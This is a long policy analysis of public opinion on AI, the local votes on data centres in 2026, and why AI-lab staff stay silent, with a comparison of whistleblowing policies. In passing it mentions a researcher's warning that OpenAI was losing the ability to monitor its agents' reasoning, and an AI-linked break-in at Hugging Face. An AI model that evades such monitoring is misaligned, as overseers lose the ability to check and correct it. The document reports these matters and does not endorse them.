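In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes in the November elections, at 1%. In the exit poll behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Both findings can be right, since a voter has only one top issue but can have several major factors. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs also came well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the election.

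Many voters seem to have come to see AI as part of the cost of living. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So they were willing to have somebody else act on AI even though it had not decided their vote. These polls can't show that the events of 2026 raised AI's rank, because the pollsters did not ask the same ranking question before and after those events.

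Politicians did pay attention. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen the governors' private polling.

### Testing which warnings move people

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which warnings about AI would lead people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times. A message that people picked as most compelling and least compelling equally often scored about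 zero.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health also scored low, mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages averaged zero. With only three messages per theme, one low-scoring message can greatly lower a theme's score, so the ranking is less reliable than the number of respondents suggests.

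The scores are also relative. A person who would never write to a politician still has to pick a best message, so the test cannot show how many people any message would move. It measured stated preference, and nobody had to sign or send anything. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme might therefore lead people to retrain instead of getting involved in politics.

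The researchers also looked for the groups that campaigners could recruit most easily. In the June survey, respondents had placed themselves on 15 scales between opposed statements. The researchers combined related answers into a few dimensions (principal component analysis), then used a statistical model to sort people into 20 clusters. They picked out five clusters of people who were more likely than average to take civic action and who either worried about AI or had jobs exposed to it, and focused on two of them.

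One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", contains an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries. They are mostly educated white-collar workers who use AI a lot and protest more than average. They are twice as likely as other respondents to think that AI could soon do almost all of their job. The "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are somewhat older and better off, and they vote and sign petitions. They feel less threatened at work but worry about future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation. They resemble the altruistic voters described by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, who care about what happens to other people as well as themselves.

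These groups are not proof that the right message produces action. Their members were already more active than average, which is partly why the researchers chose them. The message test used a separate sample, and Trippenbach and colleagues report no message scores for either group.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how a longer argument affected an audience's views. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, from the university's physics department, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human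 extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

About 180 people came and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The shift was largest among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

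This audience was unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was already about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The second survey immediately followed the talk, so whether the change lasted is unknown. The event may have made newcomers more concerned, but the survey had no question about action, so it is also unknown whether any of them later wrote to a legislator.

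### Where citizens did act

Opposition to data centres is the clearest case of citizens acting on an issue connected with AI. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped construction. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement.

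Residents did a lot of work before polling day. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes how Barry Blankenship started leading a resistance group in Trenton, Ohio, after two projects were planned near his home. A statewide coalition of lawyers and ordinary residents worked with more than a dozen communities to draft the ballot measures. Trenton's voters then banned data centres over 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour. Organisers are now collecting signatures to put a ban on large data centres into Ohio's constitution.

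It is much less clear how many projects these votes stopped. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026) counts at least six places that voted to ban construction and halt all planned facilities. But National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects projects that already have approval. Several of the new limits also apply only above a certain size or for a set period, such as 180 days. WVXU expects permitted projects in Ohio to go ahead largely as planned. None of these accounts gives a national count of projects delayed or cancelled, which would measure success better than votes won.

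The stakes of a data centre are more visible than those of a model release, because people can see the site and read their electricity bills. The decision-maker is also easier to reach, because a town council meets nearby and a ballot measure can bind it. In a town of a few thousand voters, one vote is far more likely to change the outcome than a comment sent to an AI developer.

Still, the public may be less energetic than 40 wins out of 41 suggest. Voters were already at the polls for the midterms, so answering one more question took almost no effort. The organisers did most of the work. Restrictions are also more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results are weak evidence about towns where nobody has.

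Electricity prices are an obvious rival explanation, but the polling support for it is mixed. WVXU's environment reporter, Isabel Nissley, links the Ohio votes to affordability. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of opponents named electricity costs when read a list of three reasons that also included water use and noise. In the August survey in Talking Points Memo, people answered in their own words, and only 10% mentioned utility costs, while 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

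Whichever figures are more accurate, most opponents' objections were not about the safety of AI models. A metal smelter that used as much power might have met similar resistance. But attitudes to AI play some part. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to help society are more open to having a data centre nearby.

Existing institutions also helped. Many towns already had planning procedures and a way to put questions on the ballot, so residents did not have to create one. This supports the view that a reachable decision-maker matters, but it may be hard to copy where no such channel exists. Even in America, the existing hearings were not always enough. Some of the measures required public hearings before a data centre could be approved, according to *From data centers to abortion, voters decided on a range of ballot measures* (Javaid, 2026). The best way to separate the explanations would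 be to compare towns that have similar projects and similar bills but differ in whether residents can force a vote.

### Catastrophe or everyday harm

Campaigners disagree about which dangers to stress. Trippenbach and colleagues argue for everyday harms, and their message test is the main evidence. They also cite online search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after a widely reported 2023 statement on extinction risk, while searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They attribute this to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth and engaging more easily with what affects their own lives, but acknowledge that they inferred this from research in other fields. Searches also measure curiosity, which may fade within days.

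The Harvard results give some support to stressing catastrophe, since newcomers who heard an argument about extinction became more worried. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The better argument for stressing catastrophe, however, is about what a successful campaign would achieve. At the event that Mills covered, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with a threat to human existence. Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, thought that regulating AI one issue at a time was too slow.

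Trippenbach and colleagues accept part of this. They warn that a campaign about everyday harm could end with only age limits for chatbots. They hope for rules such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability, which lawmakers might adopt because of teenage suicides but which would also apply to catastrophic risks. The data-centre votes suggest that concern about everyday harm will not lead to such rules by itself. Worries about bills and water led to limits on buildings, such as a 25-megawatt cap in Trenton, which do not affect how developers test their models.

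Some campaigns avoid the choice. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the parents' group Parents RISE!, as well as from Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign on extreme risks. Team Human's supporters are similarly mixed. One creator signed because of the July break-in, and another signed to protect the environment.

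Which danger a warning describes may also matter less than what people can do about it. The communication scholar Kim Witte's theory of fear appeals predicts that a frightening message leads to action only if people believe the proposed response will work. Otherwise they deal with their fear by avoiding the subject. On this theory, a warning about extinction could prompt more action than a warning about jobs if only the extinction warning came with a credible request.

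Researchers could test this by randomly giving people a warning about either catastrophe or jobs, and telling half of each group about an official who has promised to answer every letter. They would then offer everyone the chance to write, and would count the letters that arrive.

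## Finding out why workers stay silent

Unlike residents who oppose a data centre at a hearing, staff at an AI developer may risk their jobs by speaking up. Many keep their concerns to themselves, even though they know far more about the dangers than the residents do and work in the same building as the people who make the decisions. A manager who receives no reports can't tell whether nothing is wrong, staff are afraid to speak, or staff gave up on reporting long ago.

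### Six reasons and how to tell them apart

A worker may stay silent because she does not know where to take a concern. She may fear retaliation (punishment for speaking up, such as dismissal or a stalled career), expect that speaking up will change nothing, doubt her own judgement, or think the matter is someone else's job. She may also agree with the company, in which case her silence needs no remedy.

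| Reason | Sign that points to it | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the channel | Colleagues name different places to report, or none | If you thought a launch was unsafe, whom would you tell? |
| Fears retaliation | Concerns appear in anonymous answers or after people leave, but not under a current employee's name | What would happen to the career of someone who reported this? |
| Expects no effect | People who used to raise concerns have stopped | What happened the last time somebody raised one? |
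| Doubts own judgement | People ask a friend whether something is serious, then drop it | Could you tell a serious problem from an ordinary bug? |
| Thinks it is someone else's matter | People describe the problem freely but name another team | Whose job is it to raise this? |
| Agrees with the company | People give the same view anonymously, under their own name and after leaving | Would you have made the same decision? |

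Before any of these, a survey should ask whether the person has seen something worrying in the past year and whether they told anyone. Only those who saw something and told nobody have stayed silent. If a survey just asks everyone how safe they feel, it mixes these people with colleagues who had nothing to report.

An employer could take some of its survey questions from *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), which has separate items on whether people can voice their views on ethics effectively, whether they believe that processes for handling reports exist, and whether they expect institutions to respond. The items refer to computing institutions in general, so the employer would need to put in its own name.

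Frightened staff may not trust an anonymous survey either. A list experiment partly solves this. The surveyor gives a random half of the staff four harmless statements and asks only how many are true of them. The other half gets the same four plus "I have kept a safety concern to myself because I feared the consequences". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, about 40% of staff agree with the extra statement, and nobody has revealed their answer to it. But with 200 people in each group the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points, so the method is too imprecise for a small team.

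### What staff have told outsiders

The early evidence comes from private conversations. Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department, spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes some of their worries, such as a developer's lax approach to safety and weak measures for containing a very capable system. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said many of them had thought they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they went public.

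This fear is different from the fear of losing a salary. Someone who thinks this way stays silent to preserve her influence for a more important decision, and she can keep doing so indefinitely. Gladstone withheld names and employers and was arguing for government action, so its excerpts show that this motive exists but not how common it is.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves, and that whistleblower laws did little to help because many of the risks involved nothing illegal. They asked developers to stop banning criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to let workers report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also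 asked developers not to punish people who go public after other ways of raising concerns have failed.

The way they signed also suggests that workers stay silent more from fear than from a sense of futility. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signatory to give both his name and a current job at a developer. People who expected the letter to have no effect would have had little reason to sign at all. Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests, was less hopeful about its effect, telling TechRepublic that such letters "don't amount to much without the support of the public".

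Later evidence comes mainly from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report problems inside AI companies. Its *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) quotes an insider who did not know much about the company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. This person's ignorance of the procedures was hard to separate from fear, because asking might have drawn attention. Another insider expected a formal report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Such retaliation is hard to prove, and a written promise not to fire anyone does not rule it out.

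AIWI also surveyed staff at leading developers. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and about half were not confident they could tell whether something they saw was a serious cause for concern. Emailing staff a link to the policy would solve the first problem. The second is harder and probably calls for an independent expert whom staff can consult before deciding whether to report. These shares may not hold for all staff, because people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may trust their employer less than their colleagues do.

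AIWI has designed a further survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and has promised a report. The survey is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns people have, how they evaluate them, what stops them from speaking and which channels they know. Respondents are anonymous, so AIWI checks that they are genuine with questions only an insider could answer. On the survey page, AIWI promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This contradiction could well lead a worried employee to close the page. Companies may not welcome such research either. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one apparently threatened to retaliate against AIWI.

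People who did speak up are easier to study. AIWI compiled 22 cases. Six involve named whistleblowers, and in the other sixteen insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. All six named people had tried internal channels first, and in each case the company changed something afterwards. But AIWI picked the 22 from more than 70 cases and worked from public sources, so the collection leaves out concerns that led to no change and never became public, and it can't show how often speaking up works.

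One of the anonymous accounts describes a good reason for workers to be afraid. According to this account, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, documents and email, and used it to work out who could have leaked information to the press. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm any of the accounts.

### What software engineers say

Interviews with engineers outside the leading developers add two reasons for silence: the engineers' own insecure circumstances and their organisations' incentives. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder, Derrick Zhen, Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents. Participants named their own ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. They had already spotted problems, but these two pressures limited what they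 could do about them, and even fairly powerful engineers often could not get a concern resolved. Their sense that raising concerns was futile was at least partly accurate. Training would not have changed it, since most guidance for engineers aims to help them spot problems.

Some workers think a problem belongs to someone else. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Engineers build AI systems out of many existing parts, and those interviewed often thought the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were for the person before or after them in the chain. At an AI developer, the researchers who train a model could likewise leave its risks to the safety team, while the safety team assumes executives have accepted them. An anonymous channel does not help people who think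 like this, because they are not hiding anything.

The way researchers ask also affects the answers they get. In *Power and Play* (2024), three corporate teams and one activist team played a game meant to start a broad discussion of AI ethics. Power relations within a team and ideas about what was in "scope" affected whether people were willing to criticise. A team meeting chaired by the manager is therefore a bad place to find out why workers stay silent.

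### How shares raise the cost of speaking

AI developers pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) over several years. An employee who resigns or loses her job normally forfeits any unvested shares. The amount she could lose by speaking out should therefore fall as her shares vest, though it may rise if the company is growing fast.

Suppose a new employee receives shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years. If a complaint carries a 1% risk of dismissal, its expected cost on her first day is $20,000. After two years half the shares are hers, but the price has tripled, so the unvested half is worth $3 million and the expected cost of the same complaint has risen to $30,000. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing stock-market listings in September 2026. If unvested shares keep people quiet, more employees should speak up just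 after a large block vests, and a company could check its own records for this pattern.

OpenAI once put vested shares at risk as well. To keep equity they had already earned, departing staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The Information reports that OpenAI dropped the policy after it became public in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was "embarrassed" by it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the Right to Warn letter, had refused to sign the agreement when he left. AIWI says he risked about $2 million, 85% of his family's wealth. Few people would take that risk, and those who signed could not explain their silence without breaking the agreement.

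Owning shares can also make workers sincerely agree with the company, since it is uncomfortable to believe that their wealth depends on something dangerous. An anonymous survey would record their agreement but not the influence of the shares. Comparing staff who own many shares with staff who own few might reveal the effect, although the two groups also differ in seniority.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

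Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a 9 October statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It gave few specifics and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

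The researchers reject this explanation. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the break-in. He said managers objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he believes he was fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

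Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed it for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the researchers' letter, she told an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive message.

Outsiders can't settle this on the published evidence, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule and also be an inconvenient critic, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against critics than against everyone else. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by people who had not criticised it.

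The three also wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three had already left the company, so they could only report what they heard. But the effect is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds. Staff who don't know exactly what the three did have to guess which behaviour could get them dismissed, and the safest course is to avoid METR and keep quiet. They can't work out what is allowed from OpenAI's assurance that it welcomes debate. To reduce the uncertainty without discussing the individuals, the company could publish examples of what staff may and may not share with an outside evaluator.

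OpenAI could also test the claim by comparing how often staff raised concerns or contacted outside evaluators before and after the dismissals. A fall among staff who work with evaluators, with little change among other staff, would support it. The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with outside assessors. So far it has not, and in November it signed an agreement with METR and three others.

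### A lifetime ban on criticism at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned from Google DeepMind, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said he had raised it in a formal disclosure in September and nothing had changed. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of staff then discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984".

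On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer included the post-employment restriction. Existing contracts have not changed, and current staff told The Washington Post that they want the clause removed from those too, according to NDTV. Google also said that staff can take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

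British law already overrides such clauses for some public-interest disclosures. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban but thought it would still intimidate people. Even an unenforceable clause makes a public warning seem riskier, because the worker has to trust her own reading of the law over a contract she signed with a very large employer.

Some current staff found the gag clause only when Liguori's interview prompted them to check their contracts. The clause can't explain why those people were silent before then, though it may well have silenced colleagues who had read their contracts. Anyone studying a gag clause should first ask staff whether they know about it.

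### Leaving instead of speaking

Several researchers resigned in public in 2026, for different reasons. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company reasons to manipulate its users. The same week, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter in which he described the world as "in peril" and suggested that the company found it hard to let its values govern its actions. Scripps News reported both departures. Liguori resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries.

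Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He said Anthropic's staff did understand, but believed that Anthropic had to get there first because no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right, many people at Anthropic stay silent because they agree with the strategy even though they fear the technology, and neither a hotline nor legal protection would change that.

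An organisation learns little from an unexplained departure, as Hirschman pointed out. These four explained themselves publicly, so they used exit and voice together. Within days of Coxon's post, Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Coxon's post was not the only cause, because the Hugging Face break-in and a large staff letter had already put both men under pressure. After Liguori's interview, Google changed its contracts for new hires but defended the military work that had made her leave.

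People who resign also lose their influence inside the company, which Gladstone's interviewees had wanted to protect. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's central warning and kept their jobs. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Their example is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates public criticism, at least from senior researchers who would be hard to replace, but it is much weaker evidence of how the company would treat a junior engineer.

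Some people leave without weighing up the alternatives. Coxon described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped. If an exit interviewer asks for a list of reasons, the answers may make the decision sound more deliberate than it was.

### Whether staff had hidden their agreement

After Coxon's post, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that he had taken the group chat public and that this was good. These messages appear in a New York Times report, carried by The Irish Times, that draws on a dozen employees at several companies.

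Members of the chat already knew that they agreed and had kept their view from the public, so the messages do not point to pluralistic ignorance. The view was not entirely secret, since more than 1,300 employees of leading developers had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, individuals began to say in their own names how bad they thought the outcome could be. Within days Julie Steele of OpenAI called for companies to slow down, and Kirsch, who was still at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

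Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI thinks researchers kept quiet in public because they were scared of seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". That fits with researchers waiting for somebody else to speak first, as in Granovetter's threshold model. However, Leahy lobbies for AI regulation, and he was describing other people's motives.

Reporters also saw only some of the chats. The phrase "We've all" came from one person describing a group that worried people were more likely to join, and colleagues who disagreed had less reason to talk to a journalist. Pluralistic ignorance may still be common outside such groups, such as among engineers who never discuss the subject at work. An anonymous survey could test this by asking each person whether they favour a slower pace and what share of their colleagues they think do. If 60% are in favour but the average guess is 25%, staff are underestimating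 how many colleagues agree. If the guesses are also near 60%, something else is keeping people silent. Some staff later formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group for people who want to press their companies from inside.

### Workplaces that only use AI

HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* gives recent figures for the much larger number of people whose employers buy AI systems. It reports that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, while 90% of executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns.

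The figures come from a survey that WRITER, a company that sells an AI platform to businesses, ran with the research firm Workplace Intelligence between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* presents the work as a project for a client. WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) uses the results to argue that companies need better central control over AI, then recommends WRITER's product for this. WRITER therefore benefits when AI at work looks badly governed. This doesn't prove that the numbers are wrong, but it probably influenced the choice of survey questions and which answers WRITER promoted.

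The sample is also narrower than HRreview's news report implies. Half of the 2,400 respondents were top executives. The other 1,200, the "employees", all held non-technical jobs and already used AI at work, and half of them were managers. The survey did not cover warehouse staff and drivers monitored by AI systems. The sources also differ on where respondents were based. HRreview places them all in Britain, whereas WRITER's announcement lists the United States, Britain, Ireland, the Benelux countries, France and Germany. The survey's own page, *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), includes Australia but omits Ireland and the Benelux countries.

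The reported figures don't fully support the headline, because they measure how safe people feel, not how many saw an error and told nobody. Some of the 28% may have reported an error they saw, and some of those who felt unsafe may never have seen one. The contrast with executives is also weaker than it looks. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, up to seven in ten do not, so an executive who says staff are generally comfortable could be right about most of them and still overlook a large minority.

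The same survey also suggests why a worker might hesitate to speak up. Sixty percent of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't adopt AI, and 77% said employees who refuse to become proficient would not be considered for promotion. At such a company, an employee who reports that a tool gives dangerous answers may look like someone who doesn't want to use it. WRITER counted refusing to use AI as a form of "sabotage", along with entering company information into public tools. An employer can check for this fear by asking staff who have seen a harmful error whether they reported it and, if not, whether they worried about seeming opposed to AI.

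## Setting up a reporting channel that staff will use

An employee who fears her manager, or whose manager has ignored her before, needs someone else to report to. Most large AI developers claim to have a channel for this, but only two have published their policies. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024 and a much longer version in January 2026. Anthropic published a policy covering one kind of concern in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compared nine developers on evidence up to June 2026 and found no other public policy.

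The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features, using public documents and the companies' own survey answers. The table gives the averages for the five highest scorers.

| Group of features | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
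| Oversight and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI-specific concerns | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. The institute gave 0 wherever it had no information, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as a bad policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Some scores also conflict with company documents. OpenAI scored 0 on whether investigators and anonymous reporters can write to each other, although OpenAI (2026) promises this in its Raising Concerns Policy.

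### Which concerns to accept

The narrowest option is to accept only reports of law-breaking. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, xAI selected only violations of laws and regulations from a list of concerns. Such reports are fairly easy to investigate because a lawyer can compare what happened with the text of the law. But few laws specify how dangerous a model is allowed to be, so this option excludes most disagreements about safety decisions.

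A company can also accept reports that it has broken its own safety framework. An employee who reports such a breach can point to a sentence the company wrote, which makes her complaint hard to dismiss as a matter of opinion. Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic deals with other misconduct under unpublished internal policies.

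However, the company can rewrite that sentence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. After such a change, an employee may see the same danger but no longer have a breach to report.

The widest option is to accept reports of any credible risk. OpenAI invites any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society, such as weak safeguards against known misuse. Staff do not have to identify a broken rule before reporting. But the company will receive many reports that are really disagreements, and it has to decide how to handle them.

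OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of its AI safety policies. For an "AI Safety Concern", it only reviews whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it states that this is "not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers can close a case once they find that executives knew about a risk and accepted it, even though many worried researchers would be complaining about exactly that.

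OpenAI does have a reason for the distinction. Judging whether a model is safe takes a lot of context, and colleagues in an ordinary product discussion can often do it better than a compliance officer can. A company could keep the lighter procedure and still require whoever accepted the risk to give written reasons to the person who reported it.

### Who is protected, and how sure they must be

OpenAI protects employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to it. Its general definition of who is protected leaves out former employees, who have less to lose by speaking up. Its EU appendix adds them, along with job applicants, suppliers and shareholders, where EU law requires it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta scored higher than OpenAI on this point in the institute's comparison.

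Including contractors in a reporting policy's definition of who is covered is not enough. OpenAI asks them to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That employer may depend on OpenAI for much of its income and be reluctant to pass on bad news.

The company must also decide how sure a reporter has to be. If it demands proof, it will hear about problems late, because staff rarely have access to all the evidence. If it protects any sincere belief, investigators will waste time on far-fetched reports. Most policies use a middle standard, reasonable belief. OpenAI's policy protects an employee who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention, and she loses protection only if she knows her report is false or misleading. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also received full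 marks for their standard of belief.

Even this standard may deter people who doubt their own judgement, as about half of the staff in AIWI's survey did. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026) describes AIWI's Third Opinion service, which lets insiders ask an independent expert questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An employer could pay for a similar service and agree not to ask who used it.

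### Who receives and investigates reports

A manager who receives a report can act fastest but may be the person at fault. A compliance department is further from the dispute, though executives still set its budget. An outside firm can collect reports without knowing anyone involved, but it has to pass them to someone inside the organization. A board committee has authority over executives but meets rarely and may lack technical knowledge.

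According to AIWI, reports under Anthropic's December 2025 policy went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, and reports about him went to the company's president. Kaplan knows the framework better than almost anyone, but he is also responsible for carrying it out, so a report that Anthropic has broken it may well be about his own work. Both he and the president are co-founders. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a procedure for AI risks in which all reports would ultimately reach its Chief AI Officer, among others, which creates a similar conflict.

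OpenAI's Compliance team handles staff reports. It works with technical experts and can pass a safety concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the institute that their investigators could open a case against senior management and hire outside experts without approval. The institute could not verify this. AIWI could not tell from OpenAI's policy how independent Compliance is of the legal department and the executives. It also found no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, but the institute gave OpenAI full marks for having one.

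Using lawyers to investigate reports poses a particular difficulty. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to employers, recommends considering outside counsel partly because this strengthens the company's claim to keep an investigation confidential. AIWI lists this confidentiality as a concern because an employee who later sues over retaliation may need the investigation's records. It also quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, which warns staff that company lawyers must act in the company's interest.

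The figures behind such warnings are hard to interpret. AIWI reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, had first raised the matter internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The two groups aren't comparable, because the first includes only people whose cases succeeded. If they were, reporting internally first would carry about six times the risk of retaliation of going straight to the regulator. Reporting internally could still increase the risk, since an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

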